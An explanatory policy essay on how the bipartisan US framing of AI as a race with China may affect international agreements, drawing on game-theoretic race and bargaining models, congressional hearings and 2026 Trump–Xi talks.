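# Rivalry with China as a Bipartisan AI Consensus in the United States, and Its Effect on International Agreements

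## The idea of an AI race with China and the agreements it might affect

In the United States, politicians of both main parties describe artificial intelligence (AI) as a race against China. Republicans and Democrats disagree about how far to regulate AI companies, among other things, but prominent figures in each party say that the country has to stay ahead. The United States and China are the two leading AI powers, so an international agreement on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) would have little effect unless both joined. Some researchers and campaigners argue that talk of a race makes such agreements harder to reach. They may be right, but the talk alone doesn't prove it, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties while they were rivals.

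The idea of the race goes back about a decade. In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and American technology and defence circles took notice immediately, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. On October 7, 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The House of Representatives set up its bipartisan Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party in 2023. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and over that period their governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI.

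The *China-competition frame* presents AI policy chiefly as a contest that the United States must win against China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a narrower "arms race frame", in which AI is a contest for supremacy "rather than a shared challenge requiring coordinated oversight". That wording partly settles whether the frame obstructs international agreements, because it excludes coordinated oversight by definition. The broader definition also includes some people who want to beat China but also want to talk to it.

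### Rivalry, belief and argument

Writers on the subject often conflate the rivalry between the United States and China, the belief that AI is a race, and the use of that belief to win arguments at home.

The rivalry was evident in the spring of 2026, when the White House accused Chinese entities of stealing American technology on an "industrial scale" and Beijing blocked Meta from buying a Chinese-founded maker of AI agents, as AFP reported in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Estimates of the gap between the two countries vary with the test used. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates models, examined the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of about two months. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI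 Index Report* (2026) called the gap "effectively closed", with the best American model ahead by 2.7% in March. CAISI included benchmarks that are not public, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

Calling the AI rivalry between the United States and China a race implies that there is a finish line and that both countries are trying to reach it. In the strong version of this idea, the finish line is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as competent people, and whoever builds it first gains lasting dominance. An essay in Lawfare argues that AI competition has no finish line. Others doubt that China is racing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable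 than people. Transformer points out that China's main blueprint for AI, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI and focuses on spreading AI applications through the economy.

Published plans are imperfect evidence of what a government intends, and the heads of several Chinese AI companies say they are pursuing AGI. In Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, Ryan Hass rejects the race framing but expects China to refuse to accept second place. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the superpowers.

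Politicians also cite the race to argue for very different policies. Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* quotes Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, who accepts that "the competition itself is real" but says the narrative is "used to unlock" policies that should be judged on their own merits. Representative Andy Barr, a Republican from Kentucky, cited the race to argue for burning more coal. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cited it to argue for tighter limits on chip sales. Politicians can make this argument without much believing in the race, and those who do believe in it may still want an agreement.

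Distinguishing real rivalry from race rhetoric matters because each calls for a different remedy. If agreements fail because the two states have opposed interests, changing how Washington talks will not save them, but better information might help if Washington has misread Beijing. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, from 2018, treated the race narrative as a source of risk distinct from an actual race. Experts in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* warn that the framing may be self-fulfilling. If they are right, some of today's real rivalry began as rhetoric, and no one can cleanly separate the two.

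### What a consensus could consist of

A claim of "bipartisan consensus" can be tested only if it specifies what the parties agree on. Agreement on the *goal* means that both parties want the United States to stay ahead of China in AI. Public statements by party leaders and committee chairs are enough to show this, and Meeks himself told a hearing in January 2026 that there "seems to be an overwhelming consensus that America must lead the AI race". Such statements don't commit anyone to anything. Representative Blake Moore, a Republican from Utah, complained the same month that colleagues kept repeating the line and asked what strategies were behind it.

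Agreement on the *means* is harder to establish. These are mostly export controls, which are legal limits on selling chips, chipmaking equipment or computing access to foreign buyers. Evidence of agreement would be votes and co-sponsorships that put most members of both parties on the same side. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved a bill that would require certain chips to include a way to check their location, an idea with some bipartisan support. But the Trump administration has also let China buy some less advanced chips. Stephan Lang, a former US ambassador for information policy, described the underlying dispute to Roll Call as one between those who want to keep China from developing the technology and those who want to make it depend on American products. Both groups want to win, but the division between them is partly between Congress and the White House, so it would not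 show up in a count of Republicans against Democrats.

Agreement on refusing talks would be a separate consensus. Showing it would require majorities in both parties to oppose AI negotiations with Beijing, through bills, resolutions or at least sustained attacks on the negotiators. Silence about talks would not show whether the parties support or oppose them. Before the Beijing summit, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, brought American and Chinese researchers together and called for cooperation on AI safety. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* presented this as a break with the dominant framing in both parties, and some conservatives attacked him for it. Yet in the same article Brendan Steinhauser, whose Alliance for Secure AI works with conservative audiences, called the Chinese Communist Party an adversary but assumed that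 Washington would talk to it, as long as it did so from a position of strength.

Trump, a more consequential example, insists that the United States leads China in AI and will continue to lead, yet he agreed to the dialogue. A China hawk, a politician or adviser who favours confronting or restricting China over accommodating it, can therefore support the goal of leading in AI and the chip controls without rejecting negotiation. How many members of Congress combine these views is an empirical question.

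### A ladder of possible agreements

An international AI agreement could be anything from a telephone line between governments to a treaty that stops companies from training larger models. It helps to rank the possibilities by how much each government would give up.

An **incident channel**, the least demanding kind of agreement, is a direct line for one government to warn the other of a serious AI accident or attack. Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to create one, alongside talks that the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China calls them the China–US AI Dialogue. The case for a channel rests on rivalry, since friendly countries would have less need of one. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagines AI agents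 accidentally getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, with neither government able to assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Neither country gives up any of its lead by having a channel, so competition with China is little reason to oppose one, except for someone who objects to any dealings with Beijing. The hard questions are practical, such as what counts as an incident and who answers the call.

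An AI race could also affect agreements on **human control of military AI**. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden pledged that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account of a broader agreement that neither country should launch a major military operation without a person involved. Bessent said that this had "nothing to do with competition". The history of the nuclear pledge partly supports him. In the Brookings collection, R. David Edelman writes that defence officials in each capital had suspected the other of putting AI on or near the nuclear button, and that the pledge followed long unofficial dialogue at a time of deep mistrust. Fear of the rival helped to produce the pledge, but a race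 could also weaken it. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to speed up the automation of warfare and leave less time for decisions in a crisis. A commander who believes that the other side has automated will feel pressure to do the same.

With **shared testing standards**, both countries would use common methods to check advanced models for dangerous abilities. Bessent has spoken of exchanging "best practices" for testing models before release, which falls well short of a common standard. The idea of a race is a bigger obstacle here because countries can also compete for the authority to set standards. Earlier in 2026, Bessent wrote on X that the real threat to AI safety was letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard. Tests may also reveal what a country's best models can do, which a government that thinks it is in a race has reason to keep secret.

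**Verified limits on development** are the most ambitious kind of agreement. They would cap some feature of frontier AI, such as the computing power used to train a model, and let each party check that the other is complying. Such a limit would require the leading country to stop extending its lead, which is incompatible with treating AI as a race. Kyle Chan of Brookings calls an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", but the race framing is only one of the reasons. Rendall and colleagues note that AI can't be counted easily, as planes and missiles can, and Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) describes traditional arms control as ill-suited to AGI. These obstacles would remain even if Washington stopped talking about a race, so the absence of a treaty is weak evidence that the race framing prevented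 one.

Chan thinks Trump has more leeway to approve AI talks because he is confident that the United States is ahead. If so, a competitive outlook might make talks and other modest steps easier when the American lead looks safe and harder when it looks small.

### What Congress and the president control

Congress makes federal law and decides how the government spends money. A treaty, as the US Constitution uses the term, needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so just over a third of them can block one. The president conducts negotiations and can do much without a vote, such as opening a dialogue, issuing a joint statement, or concluding an executive agreement, an international commitment that does not go to the Senate for consent.

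Congress and the executive share power over export controls. Congress has given the executive broad authority, which presidents have used both to tighten and to loosen the controls. The Biden administration imposed the 2022 chip rules. The Trump administration allowed some sales under licence, then tightened access again on November 16, 2026, including access to overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. Congress can take back some of that discretion by statute, as the bill that Meeks supports would do. Members often attach such measures to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill.

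Yun Sun of the Stimson Center told VOA that Congress can also complicate a president's China policy through hearings, investigations and oversight. She still expected White House decisions to remain influential after the midterm elections (*Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability*, 2026).

A president can set up an incident channel, pledge to keep weapons under human control and exchange testing methods largely on his own authority. Verified limits on what private American companies may build would probably require legislation, and perhaps a treaty. The views of Congress should therefore matter most for the most ambitious agreements, and a president's success with less ambitious agreements is weak evidence that the more ambitious ones could pass.

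### The claim of obstruction, link by link

Critics of the race framing often describe its effect on cooperation as a single step. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University writes that the language of a race risks deepening mistrust when the United States and China most need to cooperate, and Transformer says that the narrative is undermining international cooperation. As a claim about American politics, this is a chain of four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

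1. *Both parties hold the frame.* They have to treat competition with China as the main point of AI policy, which is more than mentioning it when convenient.
2. *The frame shapes votes and policy.* The alternative is that politicians reach for China to support what they wanted already. A Kentucky Republican's enthusiasm for coal does not need a Chinese explanation.
3. *The resulting policy narrows the deals that either government can accept.* Political scientists call the set of international deals that a government could get accepted at home its *win-set*. American policy might shrink China's win-set as well. Samm Sacks of New America heard a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai say that the opening line of Trump's AI Action Plan, about a race for "global dominance", made life very hard for Chinese advocates of safety guardrails. That is one person's remark at second hand, but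 it describes a mechanism that researchers could look for.
4. *Without the frame, the two governments would have agreed on more.* Nobody can observe that world. The best substitutes are comparisons: between periods when the rhetoric was hotter and cooler, between rungs of the ladder, or between AI and other technologies.

Several other explanations compete with the fourth link. AFP's report in TAG24 says that little cooperation followed the 2024 nuclear pledge, and it points to China's determination to narrow the American lead. That rivalry could explain the lack of cooperation whether or not Americans described AI as a race. Chinese reluctance and the difficulty of verification are other possible explanations. The idea of an AI race could also harm cooperation more directly, if American speeches alone made the Chinese government distrustful without changing any votes in Congress.

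Events in November 2026 somewhat weakened the third link, at least for modest agreements. The Commerce Department tightened the chip rules on November 16. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two leaders met on November 19 amid fresh friction over those restrictions. Bessent returned and described an agreement on human control of military AI. The new controls did not prevent that agreement, but it is harder to tell whether they prevented a larger one.

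## What models of races and bargaining predict

Formal models can show how a belief in rivalry might prevent two governments from reaching an agreement that would benefit both, and when that belief would do no harm. Modelers assume values for how badly each side wants to win or how much it trusts the other, and none has measured how the China-competition frame affects those values. The models can therefore help identify where the frame could matter, but they can't show how large its effect has been.

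### Racing to build AI first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum μ. The team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

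A team, which could be a company or a country, gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 1 − *e* if a rival's does, where *e* stands for enmity. A disaster leaves every team with 0. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Persuading American officials that a Chinese success would be close to a catastrophe raises *e*.

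Suppose two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, and both choose the same safety level *s*, so each wins half the time. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to it and a rival win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so the expected gain from the cut is ε*se*/μ. The cut also makes the team's AI slightly more dangerous in the half of cases it would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/2. When the gain and loss are equal, the teams are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing its own choice alone. This gives *s* = μ/(2*e*), or complete safety if that figure is 1 or more.

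Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for better-informed teams. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the biggest risks, since a strong team will probably win without taking them. If both capabilities are public, the result depends on *e* and the gap between the teams' capabilities, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the weaker team would have to drop its own safety below *s* − Δ. It prefers to let the leader win as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, so the leader can choose a safety level of at most Δ/*e* without being overtaken. A team that leads a bitter enemy (*e* = 1) by 0.2 would have an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

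For two teams, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Maximum capability μ | Enmity *e* | Teams know neither capability | Each team knows its own | Both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More enmity never lowers the risk in this model, but a wider spread of capability does, because skimping on safety then gains a team less. The risk is always lowest when neither team knows either team's capability. Making both capabilities public can be safer or riskier than keeping them secret, depending on μ and *e*. In this model, news that the race is close, such as Stanford HAI's finding of a 2.7% American lead, would push the leading team towards recklessness.

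These results depend on strong assumptions, including that the team with the highest score always wins, only the winner can cause a disaster, and each team chooses only once. The model also leaves out agreements between teams, though Armstrong and colleagues mention them as a way out of a dangerous equilibrium and recommend building trust and merging projects to reduce enmity.

### When a small lead decides the race

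In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) replace the assumption that the highest score always wins with a parameter *m*, called *decisiveness*, that sets how reliably a small lead turns into victory. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1 and 88% when *m* is 10. As *m* approaches infinity, the leader always wins and the model becomes the one in *Racing to the Precipice*.

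Decisive races, in which a small lead is close to conclusive, are usually more dangerous because competitors are tempted to cut corners only when doing so is likely to change the result. Decisiveness, measured by *m*, also determines whether secrecy helps. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is higher. The earlier warning about openness therefore applies mainly to highly decisive races.

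The race frame can also do damage by exaggerating what the winner would gain. Someone who says that the first country to reach AGI will dominate the world is making a claim about how decisive winning would be, as well as about China. That claim also affects enmity, which in this model depends on both existing hostility and how much losing would harm a state's security. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that even bitter rivals would be unlikely to take great risks over a new fighter jet, because losing that race would do little harm to their security. A politician can therefore raise the pressure to race without mentioning Chinese intentions.

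Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress may add needless risk. In 2023, they could cite experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. Rendall and colleagues point out that many people now expect it within a decade. Officials may therefore find it harder to tell hype from a reasonable forecast.

The missile race of the late 1950s is the most relevant of the four historical cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues use to illustrate their model. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly in response. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the American total was over 1,000. Because the researchers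 chose this case to illustrate the model, it can't count as a test of it. In another of the four cases, South Africa developed nuclear weapons in secret and avoided setting off a race.

They also find that a democracy will take less care against an autocracy than against another democracy. This result follows from their assumption that autocracies mind disasters less, which is also a common American belief about China. They suggest, without modelling it, that a state might take less care merely because it believes its rival considers the race decisive. American speeches could influence Beijing in this way even if Chinese officials thought the speeches were wrong about AI.

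In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model a race between two states that gradually learn about a risky technology. In each period, each state decides whether to deploy the technology or wait to understand it better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard waits. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close behind, it gambles on a technology it doesn't yet know how to use safely. In that case, the shared danger falls if the laggard catches up, because it can then compete without gambling. Keeping a capable, hostile rival slightly behind could therefore be more dangerous than a tie. Stafford and colleagues advise against using this result to try to adjust the gap. They favor reducing enmity, which never increases the danger in their model.

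They also found that making a technology somewhat safer can backfire, because states may then deploy versions that had seemed too risky. Sharing safety research with China could have this effect. The risk is smaller between bitter enemies, who may be willing to deploy the riskiest version anyway, so sharing safety methods could do more good when relations are bad. The result assumes that each state can see the other's progress and that both would rather lose the race than suffer a shared disaster.

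### An agreement as a choice between restraint and racing

A simpler game shows how beliefs affect an agreement. Two governments each decide whether to restrain their frontier AI development or to race. The numbers are invented, and higher is better for the government making the choice:

| | The other side restrains | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

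Suppose a government believes the other side will show restraint with probability *p*. Its expected payoff is 4*p* from restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from racing, so restraint is the better choice when *p* is above 2/3. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Neither government would gain by cheating a partner that kept its word, and only doubt about the other's restraint can stop them from cooperating.

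The China-competition frame can create that doubt. An American government that is 80% confident of Chinese restraint expects a payoff of 3.2 from restraint and 2.8 from racing. If hearings and briefings about Chinese intentions cut its confidence to 50%, restraint is worth 2 and racing 2.5, so it races even though its goals haven't changed. Chinese officials who follow the American debate may then lower their own estimate of American restraint, which would make each side's distrust well founded. But harsh rhetoric that cut American confidence only from 95% to 70% would not prevent a deal, because 70% is still above the threshold.

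The frame can also raise the value officials place on getting ahead. Suppose they come to believe that racing against a restrained rival is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing is now worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* whatever *p* is, so even a government certain of Chinese restraint would race. The assurance game has become a prisoner's dilemma, in which both governments race although both would prefer mutual restraint. Better information about Chinese intentions would have solved the problem of low trust, but it would not change either government's choice here.

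A verified agreement could help by penalizing cheating. Suppose a government incurs a penalty of 2 if it breaks the deal while the other keeps it, but neither is penalized if both break it, because the deal has then collapsed. If inspectors catch every violation, racing against a restrained rival is worth 3 again and the threshold returns to 2/3. If they catch three in four, the expected penalty is 1.5 and the threshold rises to 80%. If they catch only half, the threshold rises to 100%. With a prize this large, even a sincere American offer would fail if verification were poor.

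An incident channel requires so little of each side that it has no outcome corresponding to the 0 in the table. The game therefore predicts that the rivalry frame will obstruct verified limits on development far more than modest agreements, at least while each government can choose for itself.

The table assumes that the governments meet only once. Real governments expect to deal with each other again, and the prospect of losing future cooperation can act as a penalty even without a treaty. The table also doesn't show where its values come from.

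### Whether winning would be worth it

Beliefs about AI affect those values as much as beliefs about China do. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion by what people expect advanced AI to do. Followers of the "dominance doctrine" expect the first country with superintelligence to gain overwhelming power over all others, which makes the prize enormous. Followers of the "extinction doctrine" expect developers to lose control of superintelligence, which makes the prize worthless. Followers of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over a large share of human work without letting one country overpower the rest, so the winner gets something closer to an ordinary economic lead.

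Many experts hedge between these views, as Amadori and colleagues acknowledge. The dominance and extinction camps largely agree about the pace of AI progress but disagree about whether anyone can control the result. A China hawk could hold either view on control, and one who expects developers to lose control of superintelligence has a strong reason to want limits on both the United States and China.

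Rendall and colleagues argued in October 2026 that an AI race would harm the interests of the countries running it. At most one of them can win, and it might not be the United States. A race could also lead to war. Two governments that can't measure the balance of power may both expect to win a war, and states have sometimes attacked to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which makes a crisis there more dangerous. But Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that preventive war is likely. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear-armed country over research that looks harmless.

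The third danger they describe is that people lose control of AI altogether. Racing leaves less time for research on how to make AI pursue the goals its designers intend (alignment), and makes it harder for the two countries to do that research together.

Two governments can end up racing even though mutual restraint would be better for both, as in the game above. The danger of losing control of AI is a stronger argument for restraint than the harm of racing to both sides, because it reduces the value of winning. If any race in the version with a prize of 5 and no penalty carries a 25% chance of a disaster worth 0 to everyone, racing against a restrained rival is worth 3.75 and mutual racing is worth 1.5. Restraint then becomes the better choice once *p* exceeds about 86%. If the chance of disaster is 40%, the threshold falls to about 55%. A government that thinks the danger is negligible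 will keep racing, which is why the disagreement about alignment matters so much to the diplomacy.

Officials can fear a rival more than a danger they accept is real. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that governments might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, this corresponds to enmity close to 1.

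Some people accept the danger and favour racing because of it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that a healthy American lead would give Washington time to work on safety and a strong position to negotiate an international regime from. Rendall and colleagues object that this argument assumes both that China would not start a war before the United States reached superintelligence and that an American government with a monopoly on it would care about safety. They add that such a monopoly could empower a dictator at home.

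Rendall and colleagues prefer to begin with safety research, either done jointly or done alone and then shared. No country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Such sharing requires little trust, but the finding about partial safety improvements in *Safety Not Guaranteed* is a reason to be careful about what is shared and when.

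They make their case in prose, without a formal model from which to calculate an equilibrium. It depends on superintelligence being possible and hard to control, and their warning against provoking a race depends on China not already racing. If China is racing, the United States gets the payoff of 0 in the table by holding back, unless an agreement changes China's behaviour too.

### Negotiating at home and abroad

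*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game. Leaders bargain with a foreign government and, at the same time, with the people at home whose formal vote or political support they need. A deal is possible only if it lies inside both countries' win-sets, meaning the agreements that would get enough support at home.

In a simple example, possible limits on frontier AI lie on a scale from 0 (most favourable to the United States) to 10 (most favourable to China). China's leaders would accept anything from 4 upwards, and Washington would accept anything up to 6. Their win-sets overlap between 4 and 6, so negotiators who split the difference would settle on 5.

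If China hawks in Congress can block anything above 5, the overlap shrinks to the range from 4 to 5, and splitting the difference gives 4.5. That deal is better for the United States than the one the president could have got without the hawks. If the hawks refuse anything above 3, however, the win-sets no longer overlap, and even skilled negotiators cannot reach an agreement.

The improvement from 5 to 4.5 is an example of *Schelling's conjecture*, the economist Thomas Schelling's argument that a negotiator who visibly cannot make concessions may extract them from the other side. Telling Xi that Congress would never accept a proposal can help a president, but only if Xi believes it, the president wants a deal, and the limit set by Congress leaves room for one. American negotiators may not know the least China would accept, so trying to move the result from 5 to 4.5 could accidentally end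 the talks.

China can use the same tactic. If Chinese hardliners raise their country's minimum to 5.5 while Congress keeps Washington's at 5, no deal is possible, although either constraint alone would have allowed one. American rhetoric may help raise China's minimum, as the Chinese participant whom Samm Sacks heard in Shanghai seemed to suggest. If it does, hawkishness in the United States weakens the American negotiator it was supposed to help.

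Ratification rules also matter. Suppose that 60 senators would accept terms up to 6 and the other 40 would accept nothing above 3. A measure that needed a simple majority could pass at 5. A treaty would need 67 votes, and to win the last seven the president would have to lower the terms to 3, which China would refuse. One party can therefore block a treaty without a bipartisan consensus. A bipartisan consensus would matter more for agreements that the president could otherwise make alone, because it could produce the votes to restrict his authority or override a veto.

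A president can try to enlarge the overlap by offering something in exchange. Relaxing chip controls is an obvious candidate, unless Congress has fixed them in law. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models such a bargain, in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries. Each side keeps to the pact out of self-interest. When technological leadership brings large rewards, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two countries is neither too wide nor too narrow. Many China hawks would find such sharing very hard to accept, so a bargain that works between the two governments might still fail in Washington.

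Milne (2011), in *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations*, used archival research on the Vietnam talks to challenge Putnam's theory as a description of real leaders. The theory better fits the talks before the Falklands War, in which British and Argentine negotiators reached several tentative agreements that each failed for lack of domestic support. An American equivalent would be a draft AI agreement with China that Congress blocked, or that the president dropped because he expected Congress to block it. If Schelling's conjecture held, there should instead be signed agreements in which Chinese negotiators made concessions because they believed Congress would accept nothing less.

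## What officials in Washington and Beijing say about an AI race

The models of racing and bargaining require estimates of how much each government fears its rival and how much it values winning. Hearings, speeches and official plans are the most direct public evidence of both, but they are hard to interpret because a politician who calls AI a race may be stating a belief, promoting a bill, or both.

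### How members of Congress use the race

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, opened a subcommittee hearing in the autumn of 2016 by warning that ceding leadership in AI to China, Russia and others could have grave implications for national security, Roll Call reports. Beijing published its national AI plan the following year. By 2026 members of both parties were routinely making Cruz's point.

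Some of the sharpest language comes from a 2025 hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, reported in Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, then the committee's senior Democrat, said that China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI" and would use it to surveil and suppress Americans. Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, called AI the new Cold War and "the Manhattan Project of our generation". Nobody Fox Business quotes doubted that there was a race, but they disagreed about how cautious the country could be. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said that safety and speed were conflicting values and asked whether pursuing safety would make the United States lose. Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank, was more worried about going too slowly. Two other witnesses, Mark Beall of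 the AI Policy Network and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wanted federal rules soon, arguing that an accident with no law in place would lead to much harsher rules.

Mahnken also suspected that there was "no parallel conversation" about AI risks in China. As worded, that was wrong, because Xi Jinping had told the Politburo in April 2025 to prepare for AI's "unprecedented risks and challenges".

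The Senate Banking Committee held a similar hearing in June 2026, with "American Dominance" in its title. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said the country could not let China gain a technological edge, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, said no contest mattered more for America's future. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reported support from both parties for keeping the lead.

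Members attach very different proposals to this shared premise. The examples below come from Roll Call and from *Mutually Assured Deregulation*.

| Member | Occasion | What the member used the race to support |
|---|---|---|
| Chuck Schumer, Democrat, New York | Speech, June 2023 | A framework for regulating AI without stifling innovation |
| Ted Cruz, Republican, Texas | Announcement of a Senate hearing, 2025 | Sparing developers "European-style regulations" |
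| Brett Guthrie, Republican, Kentucky | Committee markup, January 2026 | Letting the president waive some environmental rules for refineries of critical minerals |
| Jake Ellzey, Republican, Texas | House hearing, January 2026 | Investment in energy for data centres |
| Gregory Meeks, Democrat, New York | House hearing, January 2026 | Tighter limits on chip sales, and criticism of the Trump administration |
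| Brian Mast, Republican, Florida | Committee action on a bill, 2026 | Chips that can verify their own location |

Belief in an AI race with China leads some members of Congress to support regulation and others to support deregulation, so it doesn't reliably predict how they will vote. It is a more reliable predictor of their positions on chips. Mast and Meeks, who lead their parties on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, both concluded that China should have less access to American hardware.

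No one in the table cited the race as a reason to refuse talks with Beijing. Their proposals concern what Americans may build at home and sell abroad. Critics who attacked Bernie Sanders for appearing with Chinese scientists came closer to making that argument. According to Transformer, Doug Kelly, who runs the advocacy group American Edge Project, said that lawmakers like Sanders were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. But Kelly is not a member of Congress, and his complaint was about regulation and data centres.

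### Whether a foreign threat unites the parties

The political scientist Rachel Myrick tested the general idea that a foreign threat, such as one from China, pulls Republicans and Democrats together in *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (2021). She reasoned that a threat might give politicians of both parties the same alarming information about an adversary, or might make people feel more like Americans and less like partisans.

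Myrick tested the effect of shared information with a computational analysis of congressional speeches, checking whether security threats made the parties talk about foreign adversaries more similarly. She used opinion polls to test the effect of shared identity, checking whether Americans disliked the other party less when threats were high. She then tested both effects in a survey experiment that heightened a security threat from China. She found little support for the idea that threats unite the parties. People's responses mostly reflected the domestic politics of the moment.

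Her work predates the surge of interest in AI, so it doesn't show whether AI is an exception, but it gives a reason to doubt that the consensus will last just because the rivalry does. Meeks has already used the shared goal to criticize the president, accusing the administration of treating export controls as a bargaining chip in tariff talks. A party out of power could attack an AI agreement in the same way, even if many of its members thought the terms were reasonable.

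### The language of threat

*Securitisation* is the process by which people come to treat a subject as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. According to the theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in 1998, people make a problem a security issue by the way they talk about it. Someone declares that a danger threatens a group's survival. The declaration can fail, but if the audience accepts it, the subject leaves ordinary politics and measures that would normally be ruled out become acceptable.

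By this standard, Krishnamoorthi's warning about AGI is an attempt at securitisation, while Guthrie's remark at a markup on mineral refineries is much closer to routine persuasion. Blake Moore's worry that the phrase was losing its impact suggests that repetition can weaken such attempts.

The theory is useful here mainly for asking what the threat is. Some officials fear advanced AI itself, whoever builds it, and see China as another possible victim, while others fear AI in Chinese hands. A statement that AI has become a "security issue" could refer to either fear, and the two have nearly opposite implications for an agreement with Beijing.

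Two studies have systematically examined official language about AI. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach classified the witnesses by the interest they represented and coded passages by the understanding of AI they expressed. Three themes dominated: AI will bring enormous benefits, AI is inevitable, and what Leach calls "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies are building technology that carries the country's values and interests.

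Only some of the nationalist passages are about China. Rijul Gupta, who ran a company that detects deepfakes, cautioned the senators against China's state-driven approach to regulation. Senator Chris Coons of Delaware worried that Chinese developers were building Communist Party values into their AI, and asked how to promote AI that strengthens open societies. William Dally of Nvidia spoke of balancing concerns about security and misuse against keeping the American lead. Leach argues that industry witnesses laid out these ideas and senators then adopted them.

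The senators Leach quotes on this theme are all Democrats, whose party controlled the Senate at the time. Her examples are evidence that Democrats spoke this way before Trump's return, but they are little evidence of how Republicans spoke. She selected representative passages and did not report how often each theme occurred. The transcripts also can't show where senators got their ideas, and Coons may have been worried about Chinese AI long before a chief executive mentioned it.

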